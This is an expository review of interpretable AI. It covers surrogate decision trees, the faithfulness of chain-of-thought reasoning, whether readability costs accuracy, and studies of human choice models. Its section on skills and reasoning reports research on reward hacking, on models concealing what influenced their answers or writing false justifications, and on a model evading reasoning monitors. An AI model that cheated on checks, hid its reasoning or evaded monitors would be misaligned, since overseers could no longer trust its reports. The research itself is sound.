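Suppose the network braked in four of ten recorded situations. A common measure of how mixed a group is equals $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, where *p* is the share of situations with braking. Here it is 0.48. Splitting the situations by whether the gap is under two seconds might produce one group of five with four cases of braking and another of five with none. The measure is 0.32 for the first group and 0 for the second, an average of 0.16. Splitting by whether it is raining might put two cases of braking in each group of five, which leaves the average at 0.48. The tree therefore splits on the gap, which gives the lower average.

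The last step measures fidelity, the share of situations in which the surrogate agrees with the network. Accuracy is the share in which it gives the correct answer. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, writes them as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_W(x), f_B(x))], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_W(x), h(x))]$$

where $f_W$ is the surrogate, $f_B$ is the network, *h* gives the correct answer, and ℓ is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement.

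Zhou pointed out in 2004 that fidelity to the network and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. Suppose a network brakes correctly in 90 of 100 situations and too late for cyclists in the other ten. A tree that copies it perfectly has a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent. A tree that always brakes correctly has a fidelity of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent. Engineers who want to replace the network should choose the tree that brakes correctly. If they want to keep the network and understand it, that tree would hide the danger to cyclists. Zhou therefore advised researchers to pick one aim, and Bewley agrees that there is no sensible compromise.

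Fidelity is harder to define for an agent, because its actions affect which situations it meets next. Researchers can compare the network with its surrogate in situations that the network reaches, in situations that the surrogate reaches, or in a selection of important ones, and each choice can give a different figure. If a surrogate tree drives a car, makes ten decisions a second and agrees with the network on 99.9 per cent of them, the two disagree about once every 100 seconds. One disagreement can put the car in a position that the network never reached, for which the tree had no training examples.

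Bewley describes an earlier experiment in which he and others fitted trees to several car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies in more than 99.9 per cent of test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones. In another group's experiment with a Mario game, a tree's average reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the network's. Adding a seventh layer doubled the tree's size but brought no improvement.

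One way to improve a tree is to let it act, record what the network would have done in the situations that follow, and refit the tree with these examples. This helped in an experiment that Bewley describes, but the researchers also used the tree to prove that the network was stable and robust. Bewley doubts that such proofs carry over from the tree to the network, because the tree may have been fitted to situations that rarely arise when the network acts. This problem does not arise if the tree itself takes control, as it does in SkillTree.

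### What has a skill learned?

A skill's name and its written reward function describe only what designers wanted from it. Suppose divers appeared only near the sea bed while the rescuing skill in NEXUS was training. The network could then earn its reward by learning just to dive. The name and the code would still refer to rescuing, and people would discover the difference only when a diver appeared near the surface.

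An experiment with a language model produced a gap of this kind. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst tasks they could find. An automatic check scored each task, but many of the tasks were faulty or impossible, so cheating was often the only way to earn a reward. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many other graded tasks.

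In tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Someone who knew only the subject of the training tasks would not have predicted that a visible grader could matter so much. The experiment used deliberately bad tasks, so it can't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

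A benchmark by the company Gray Swan gives a rough idea of how often current models cheat. According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article in TechRadar, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios. Two Claude models cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, and models from several other companies exceeded 10 per cent. Even at the lowest rate, an agent with 100 chances to cheat each day would do so almost once a day.

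The best way to check a skill's name is to separate things that always occurred together in training. For the submarine, that means placing divers at different depths, and for a language model, running the same task with and without a visible grader. Running each skill on its own, as SkillTree does, is also useful for skills that already have names.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, is a readable level produced by an opaque network. The text can affect the answer because the network takes it as input when producing the answer. But the answer can also depend on information that never appears in the text.

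For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

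These models are no longer current, and the test may be too strict. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on later work that Zaman and Srivastava published in July 2026. They found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A low rate of mentions therefore shows that the written steps are incomplete, but not that they played no part in the answer.

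Training can make the omissions worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run that was not part of any released model put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

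Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had probably grown. If shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start, unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 (0.364 × 126). In a similar run where the reasoning was not visible, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

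Google says it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, also rules out using the monitors' results as a training signal. The drawback is that when a monitor finds a fault in the reasoning, developers can't train it away directly and have to look for its cause, such as a training task that rewards cheating.

Some evidence suggests that most models can't easily disguise their reasoning on purpose. *AI models can barely control their own reasoning, and OpenAI says that's a good sign*, an article in The Decoder, describes a test in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, and most were below 10. However, Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its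 reasoning than any current model, and thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Low control is also only partly reassuring, because the models in the hint test left things out without being told to.

Another remedy is to train models to mention what influenced them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers suggested by a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. The table shows the results after the reinforcement learning.

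| Earlier training | Responses that exploited a cue without mentioning it | How often the model mentioned a cue's influence |
|---|---|---|
| To mention cues | 6% | 94% |
| To resist cues | 99% | 1% |
| None | 88% | 10% |

Training the model to mention cues didn't stop it from exploiting them, but made the exploitation much easier to detect. The habit of mentioning cues carried over to the later stage, which used cues that had not appeared in the earlier training. The experiment did not cover influences from outside the question, such as a preference the model acquired in training.

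Even extensive reasoning can mislead its reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not report how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse. In other researchers' tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that were not evident from the actions alone. A sensible precaution would be to have a monitor judge the actions before reading the reasoning, so that the reasoning could raise further suspicions but not cancel an earlier warning.

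## Does readability cost predictive accuracy?

Results from the agents described so far are mixed. SkillTree's decision tree chose skills about as well as a neural network did, while the eight linear experts in SMOSE scored much lower than a large network in the Ant task. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are normal. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, suggests an inherent trade-off between performance and explainability. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) reproduces the chart and shows why the trade-off appears only sometimes.

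Rudin rejects the general claim that making a model readable reduces its accuracy. She argues that when data have meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. People can also find and correct mistakes in a readable model, which may make it more accurate than the opaque model they would otherwise have used.

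### Many models with almost the same accuracy

One argument for Rudin's view concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If *H* is a class of models, *R*(*h*) is the error rate of model *h*, and ε is the loss of accuracy that people will accept, the set is

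$$\{h \in H : R(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} R(h') + \varepsilon\}$$

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no readable one. The argument then goes:

1. In many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, for instance because the outcome is partly random and no model can do much better than the rest.
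2. A large set of accurate models probably includes a readable one.
3. Researchers should therefore look for a readable model before they settle for an opaque one.

Suppose 1 per cent of the models in a class are accurate, and the class has 500 readable models that are each as likely to be accurate as the others. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the 500 is accurate is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If only one model in 100,000 is accurate, that probability is 99.5 per cent.

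Readable models can all fail for the same reason. If a driver changes lanes when exactly one of two conditions holds, no rule that adds up a weight for each condition can reproduce this, whatever the weights. The size of the Rashomon set therefore isn't enough to settle whether an accurate model can also be readable. Semenova and Rudin have proposed a theoretical tool for identifying problems that have a simpler but accurate model, so researchers can at least consider the question one problem at a time.

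A large Rashomon set also brings back the problem of identifiability, because it may contain several readable models that give different reasons.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues avoid having to define readability. They assume only that somebody can sort the models in a class *H* into readable and unreadable ones, without looking at the training data. Requiring readability then means choosing from a smaller class. The error rate of the model that training produces, $\hat{h}$, has two parts:

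$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. It can't fall when people restrict the class, because the larger class contains every model in the smaller one. The estimation error arises because training has only a limited sample of data and may pick the wrong model. Let *g* be the largest difference, for any model in the class, between its error rate on the training data and its true error rate. Then:

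1. The true error rate of the chosen model is at most its training error plus *g*.
2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model, because training picks the model with the lowest training error.
3. The training error of the best model is at most its true error rate plus *g*.

The estimation error is therefore at most 2*g*. In a smaller class, *g* is the same or lower, because fewer models could fit the training data by luck. So restricting the class can raise the first part of the error and lower the limit on the second. The following invented figures for a model of lane changes show how the balance between the two can depend on the amount of data.

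| | Readable rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model in the class | 10% | 7% |
| Estimation error with 500 recorded choices | 2 points | 8 points |
| Total | 12% | 15% |
| Estimation error with 500,000 recorded choices | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Total | 10.1% | 7.5% |

Readability is most likely to improve accuracy when data are scarce and the readable models suit the problem, and most likely to reduce it when data are plentiful and no readable model can express the real pattern. Rudin's examples and the opposite ones can therefore both be correct.

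The proof assumes that training finds the model with the lowest training error, which can be harder when the model must be readable. Dziugaite and colleagues mention a case where a computer can't feasibly find a short logical formula that explains the data, but can find a longer one. Researchers may then report a loss of accuracy even though a good readable model exists.

### Comparisons on tables of data

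Most direct comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a named feature. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven common machine-learning models with seven generalised additive models. Like the pneumonia model described earlier, an additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature. After 68,500 runs on 20 datasets, the researchers concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. Readable models could still be less accurate on particular datasets.

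The difference in accuracy can be small. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable additive model called an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The readable model also assessed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best opaque model took more than 19 minutes.

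Older readable methods can do much worse than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost with logistic regression and single decision trees on seven datasets. On one, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost scored 0.974. The better of the two readable methods on each dataset scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost. The comparison has no additive models, which might have narrowed the gap further.

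It is therefore important to try several kinds of readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. For choosing between two categories, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were a poor guide to which method would work. Methods that aim for especially compact models took much longer to train.

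Making only one level readable may reduce accuracy even less. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) keeps the opaque network that represents each case and replaces the final step with a weighted comparison to known examples. Across 55 datasets, the three readable versions averaged 82.79 to 82.88 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.91 per cent with an opaque final step. The best version of the original model reached 83.33 per cent. A person can see which examples counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the new case.

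All these comparisons used data that people had already put into named columns. The results are weak evidence about pixels or raw text, where Ma, Liang and Li's blocks stayed accurate only when they were too large for anyone to read.

### A language model trained on human choices

Models of human choice offer a more relevant test. Psychologists have spent decades developing readable models of particular tasks, so opaque models can be compared with strong readable ones. No model can predict every choice because people are inconsistent, but a good opaque model can help researchers roughly estimate how much is predictable.

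The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on text versions of 160 psychological experiments, containing about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Centaur learned to predict only the participants' responses in this text.

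Binz and colleagues kept back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A lower score is better. A model that always gives two options equal chances scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The table shows average scores for these participants and for three experiments that were not in the training data.

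| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Readable cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made (e⁻⁰·⁴⁴), and a score of 0.56 means 57 per cent. Centaur's lead on a single choice is modest, but it beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

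The gap of 0.12 probably overstates how much readability reduces predictive accuracy. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, so the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Centaur, by contrast, receives everything a participant did earlier in the session and may adjust to that person's habits.

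Second, the cognitive models may omit patterns that a readable model could include. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response without seeing the person's other responses, and it only matched the cognitive models. So its lead in these experiments came from using the order and context of people's choices, and some patterns of that kind are easy to write down.

The large gap in the test with three slot machines needs similar caution. The cognitive model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options, but Binz and colleagues had fitted its parameters to a task with two machines. The result shows that these parameters transferred badly. A readable model fitted to choices among three machines might have done much better.

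### What is behind Centaur's lead?

Several critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed its input on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They tried three versions:

- They removed the instructions and kept the description of what happened during the task.
- They removed everything except the choices.
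- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first and third versions, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. If it had followed the misleading instruction, it would have answered J every time and predicted people's choices badly. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues in the data instead of understanding the instructions.

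Such cues can be powerful. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A rule that knows this and nothing else scores

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$$

which is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56. Such a rule is also perfectly readable. To the extent that Centaur's lead comes from habits of this kind, psychologists could close part of the gap by adding the habits to their models.

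But the cues don't explain everything, because Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the changed versions. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, also found evidence that Centaur doesn't just rely on a simple shortcut. They tested it on nine studies of how people read computer code, a subject far from its training data. Its predictions were closer to people's responses than Llama's were. It also gained more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on earlier responses. Lehmen and colleagues did not compare Centaur with readable models, so their result doesn't show whether requiring readability would reduce accuracy in these studies.

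A model can also predict the next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often for the first 50 trials, and the second pays out more often after that. The participant picks the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it made the choices itself.

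Namazova and colleagues found something similar when they ran Centaur on a task of this kind. It adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine. Llama was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more realistically. The choices in the prediction test came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so this part of the evidence is less direct.

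The second task also used two slot machines, but varied how many free choices people had left. People explore more when they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the human pattern in how often it chose the better machine as the trials went on, so a model can roughly match people's total earnings without matching how their choices change over time.

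In a third task, players had to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur had not been trained on this task. A readable model designed for card sorting predicted and imitated people's choices better than Centaur did.

Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about a standard two-stage decision task without training them on it. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that a good fit doesn't show that a model works like a mind, since very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and behaves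 implausibly when given absurd instructions. They also doubt that psychologists would learn much from it even if it behaved like a person.

These objections are convincing arguments against using Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less if researchers only want to know which choices are predictable. Its mechanism can then be quite unlike a human one, as long as its predictions are accurate on new data.

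### Using an opaque model to improve a readable one

In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a method that uses an opaque model in this limited way. They called it scientific regret minimisation. It works as follows:

1. Fit a readable model to people's choices, and obtain an opaque model that predicts the same choices well.
2. For each choice, calculate how much better the opaque model did, $\Delta = \ln p_{\text{opaque}} - \ln p_{\text{readable}}$.
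3. Collect the choices with the largest differences.
4. Look for a pattern in them, and revise the readable model to include it.
5. Fit the revised model and repeat.

Many of the readable model's worst mistakes may be random, which is a reason not to study all of them, even though that would be simpler. Suppose the readable model gives two choices a probability of 20 per cent each. The opaque model also gives the first choice 20 per cent, so Δ is 0 and the choice may just be noise. It gives the second choice 90 per cent, so Δ is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, and the readable model has missed something that made that choice predictable.

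The method used to require a large experiment to train an opaque model for each task. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur, for a task with fewer than 100 participants. Participants had to say which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how often each expert was right (90, 80, 70 or 60 per cent of the time).

The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule from the data: choose the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where the rule and Centaur differed most. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert had approved it.

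They therefore replaced the either-or rule with a mixture of two strategies. One counts all approvals equally. The other, called take-the-best, gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the best expert outweighs the other three together. The value of a product with ratings *x* is

$$V(x) = \sigma\, w_{\text{best}} \cdot x + (1 - \sigma)\, w_{\text{equal}} \cdot x$$

where σ is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how much a person relies on the better experts. Suppose the first and fourth experts approve product A, and the last three approve product B. B has more approvals, so the original rule chooses it. If σ is 0.9, A is worth 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21 and B is worth 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.09, so the new rule favours A. With σ below 0.8, it would favour B.

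In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), a language model also revises the behaviour model. The researchers started from three standard strategies. They gave Qwen3-32B the code of the current model and every choice for which Δ was at least 0.05, asked for an improved version, and repeated this five times. They ran the whole process ten times from each starting strategy.

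The table compares the results by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. A model's AIC is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability the model gives to the observed choices.

| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| Rule suggested by DeepSeek-R1 | 181.7 |
| Mixture found by the researchers | 71.7 |
| Automatic revision, average | 80.7 |
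| Automatic revision, best | 71.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |

The researchers' mixture closes the whole gap in predictive accuracy and still fits on one line. The best automatic model predicts equally well, and many of the automatic models similarly give extra weight to the best expert. This is strong evidence that the earlier readable models predicted badly because they lacked a particular pattern, not because they were readable.

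However, the scores are probably somewhat too favourable. Binz and colleagues fitted the mixture to each participant and judged it on the same choices that the idea for it came from. AIC penalises extra parameters, but not the number of ideas researchers try before finding a good one. The best automatic score is also the best of many attempts. A fairer test would be to fix the revised rule and try it on new participants.

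The method also depends on what the opaque model has learned. If Centaur predicts a choice because people tend to press the same key twice, the revised model may gain a rule about keys instead of products. If neither model predicts a choice, the method does not show that anything is missing.

### Very small networks

Researchers can also look for readable models without using an opaque one as a guide, for example by training a neural network small enough to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, published in Nature in 2025, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one choice to the next, with only one to four units. In several reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than classical cognitive models did, and about as well as larger networks did.

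With a single unit, the memory is one number, *h*, and the network updates it after each trial:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \text{choice}_t, \text{reward}_t)$$

With two options and a reward that either comes or doesn't, a trial has four possible outcomes. A researcher can draw one curve for each outcome to show how much *h* changes from any starting value. Together, the four curves fully describe how the network's memory changes.

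The curves are easy to compare with a classical theory. A standard learning rule changes the value *V* of the chosen option by α(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.3, a reward raises *V* by 0.15 when *V* is 0.5, but by only 0.03 when *V* is 0.9. Plotted against *V*, this change is a straight line. If the network's curve bends, the animal may learn at different speeds in different situations, which the standard rule leaves out.

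With four units, the memory is a point in four dimensions, so nobody can draw it in one picture. The curves show how the memory changes, but a researcher must also work out what it stands for.

### Programs that describe how people choose

Another way is to search for models written as short programs. In *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues had a language model propose changes to programs and kept the versions that best fitted data from three species performing a reward-learning task. For each species, the search found programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive models. This shows that the earlier models were not the best readable ones, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is still lost by requiring models to be readable.

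In November 2026, Kwon, Seo and Lee, in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, described a similar system called DisCo, which adds checks on the programs. It goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes new programs by changing and combining good earlier ones.
2. A validator rejects any program that breaks the rules of prediction, for example by using the choice it is supposed to predict or by looking at later trials.
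3. The system fits each program's parameters to the first half of a participant's trials and scores it on the second half.
4. From time to time, the language model simplifies programs whose parameters overlap or hardly differ between people.

Kwon and colleagues tried this on a planning task, a learning task and a memory task, with 200 candidate programs in each run. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which is similar to AIC but usually penalises extra parameters more heavily. The table shows scores for participants whose data the search had not used. The guessing scores are for a model with no parameters that gives every option the same chance.

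| Task | Participants in the dataset | Guessing | Best standard model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | about 277 | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 386 | about 99 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 1,358 | about 69 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

DisCo improved on the standard models in all three tasks. Starting from an established theory helped in the planning task but hurt in the other two. Kwon and colleagues did not report how an opaque model did on the same data, so the remaining gap between DisCo and such a model is unknown.

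Reading DisCo's program for the learning task gives psychologists a prediction they could test directly. In this task, one of three options is usually better than the others, and the best option changes every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's program has a single learning rate, but the value of options a person hasn't chosen fades over time. It predicts that people will take longer to return to an option the longer they have ignored it.

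The checks were essential, because a readable program can get a good score by using information it shouldn't have. When Kwon and colleagues removed both the validator and the simplifying step from one version of the planning search, some programs used the choice they were meant to predict, and 17.8 per cent of the accepted programs gave different answers to the same input. The average score fell from 221 to 158 (lower is better), but scores varied enormously between runs.

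Kwon and colleagues also tested GeCCo, an earlier system that uses language models to write cognitive models. Only three of its five runs in each task produced a valid final program. In the memory task, those programs averaged 838, far worse than guessing. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is partly because GeCCo doesn't split the data during its search and may overfit. The comparison in that task is therefore weak evidence about how good the two searches are in general.

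### Programs that reproduce mistakes

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, also from November 2026, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues applied program search to harder problems. They studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

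For each wrong answer, the method starts with a program for the correct rule. The method gives a language model the wrong answer, and the model generates changes to a few lines of the program. The method then runs each changed program and keeps it only if it produces exactly that wrong answer. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the shape on the right red. A program that does this also fits the puzzle's first two examples, but not the third.

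The programs reproduced 49.1 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers given by people. They reproduced between 51.5 and 62.8 per cent of language models' wrong answers, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. On the puzzles where LeGris and colleagues tried searching through every change to a single line, that search reproduced only 25.8 per cent of the human mistakes, about half as many as their own method did.

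The programs suggest that people often simplify the rules. On one set of puzzles, programs for wrong answers were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than programs for the correct rules. The method tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, and those programs were only 5.2 per cent shorter. The extra shortening must therefore come from the mistakes.

However, these percentages are not comparable with Centaur's or DisCo's scores, because the language model is given a person's answer before it writes the program. The method therefore explains answers and doesn't predict them. It also found a median of two different programs for each mistake it could reproduce, and the answer alone can't show which one the person followed. Researchers could test prediction by giving the same person another grid for the same puzzle. If the person still believes that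 the shape on the right should be red, the program should produce their next mistake as well.

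## Do people understand a model better when they are shown its levels?

Researchers often call a model readable without asking anyone to read it. Emunds and colleagues, for example, counted rules and conditions, and Ma, Liang and Li named their blocks themselves. Those who do test readers usually measure whether people like an explanation, feel they understand the model, or can predict what it will do. Explanations that succeed on one of these measures often don't succeed on the others.

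### Liking, feeling and predicting

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much people liked explanations of an agent's behaviour and how well they could predict what it would do. The agents searched a simulated building for victims. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. The researchers fitted a decision tree to an agent's recorded actions and had a language model turn the tree's path for one decision into a short explanation. They asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation.

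The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80 per cent of the time. The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from raw recordings of the agent's actions. Yet people did not significantly prefer the more helpful explanations to the ones based on recordings. Some participants noticed that an explanation based on the recordings didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also preferred explanations by a human expert, which helped them predict about equally well, and they could not reliably spot invented facts.

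Some participants saw the tree's path put into words by a simple template. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the language model's version of the same path as with the template version. People may be able to follow every rule in a list and still find the list hard to use.

People's feeling that they understand is also an unreliable guide. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, taught 200 people how a simulated AI sorted charts into two classes. A highlighted region on each chart was supposed to show the part that determined its class. The highlighting matched the true region completely for some people and overlapped it by 85, 70 or 55 per cent for others. After 20 practice charts with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

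People predicted less accurately with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with a perfect match, but even with a perfect match only some did well. Their ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users of a real model usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether their feeling of understanding is reliable. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, some people who had predicted well described the wrong one.

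Showing people the inside of a model can please them without changing what they do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people writing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot misjudged how strongly it would show 11 of 15 personality traits. They liked a display of predictions based on the model's internal activity, and it increased their trust, but it did not change their designs in the ways the researchers had expected.

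### A robot that chooses in stages

Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether levels help. In *HiBRIDGE*, they built models for a robot that talks with two or three people, and compared explanations from a model with levels and one without.

A separate network first decides whether the robot should speak. If so, the robot has to address either one person or the whole group, with one of five kinds of utterance. The "flat" model chooses among all ten combinations at once. One version of the staged model divides the choice as follows:

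1. Address one person or the whole group.
2. Start something new or respond to what came before.
3. If starting, ask a question or make a statement. If responding, acknowledge, follow up or answer.

Another version chooses the addressee last. In both versions, each stage gives every option a probability, and the model multiplies the probabilities along each path, as Wang and Paschke's concept tree does. The robot takes the path with the highest product, even if that path doesn't start with the most likely first option. Suppose the first stage gives 55 per cent to addressing one person and 45 per cent to addressing the group. If the most likely utterance has a probability of 30 per cent for one person and 80 per cent for the group, the products are 16.5 and 36 per cent, so the robot addresses the group. Someone who thought the robot settled on an addressee before considering what to say would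 wrongly predict that it would address one person.

The stages have clear names, but each is a neural network, and the model's input is 158 numbers about the conversation. People can therefore see what each stage decides but cannot read how it reaches that decision.

Nigro and colleagues tested the models on 91 recorded conversations from a shopping mall, a memory clinic and a negotiation game. The table shows how often a model's first choice matched the recorded one. The Bayesian versions use a range of plausible values for each weight in the network, instead of one fixed value, and average the resulting predictions.

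| Model | Shopping mall | Memory clinic | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method tested | 47.8% | 57.8% | 49.1% |
| Flat | 54.9% | 74.1% | 59.9% |
| Staged, addressee first | 57.6% | 75.8% | 59.4% |
| Staged, addressee last | 53.2% | 76.2% | 55.5% |
| Flat, Bayesian | 64.0% | 80.2% | 67.8% |
| Staged, addressee first, Bayesian | 63.2% | 78.2% | 67.1% |
| Staged, addressee last, Bayesian | 59.6% | 78.6% | 65.0% |

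Adding stages generally had no significant effect on accuracy, while the Bayesian method often improved it. Designers could therefore add named stages here with little or no loss of accuracy. This leaves open whether the stages help people.

### What the stages did for readers

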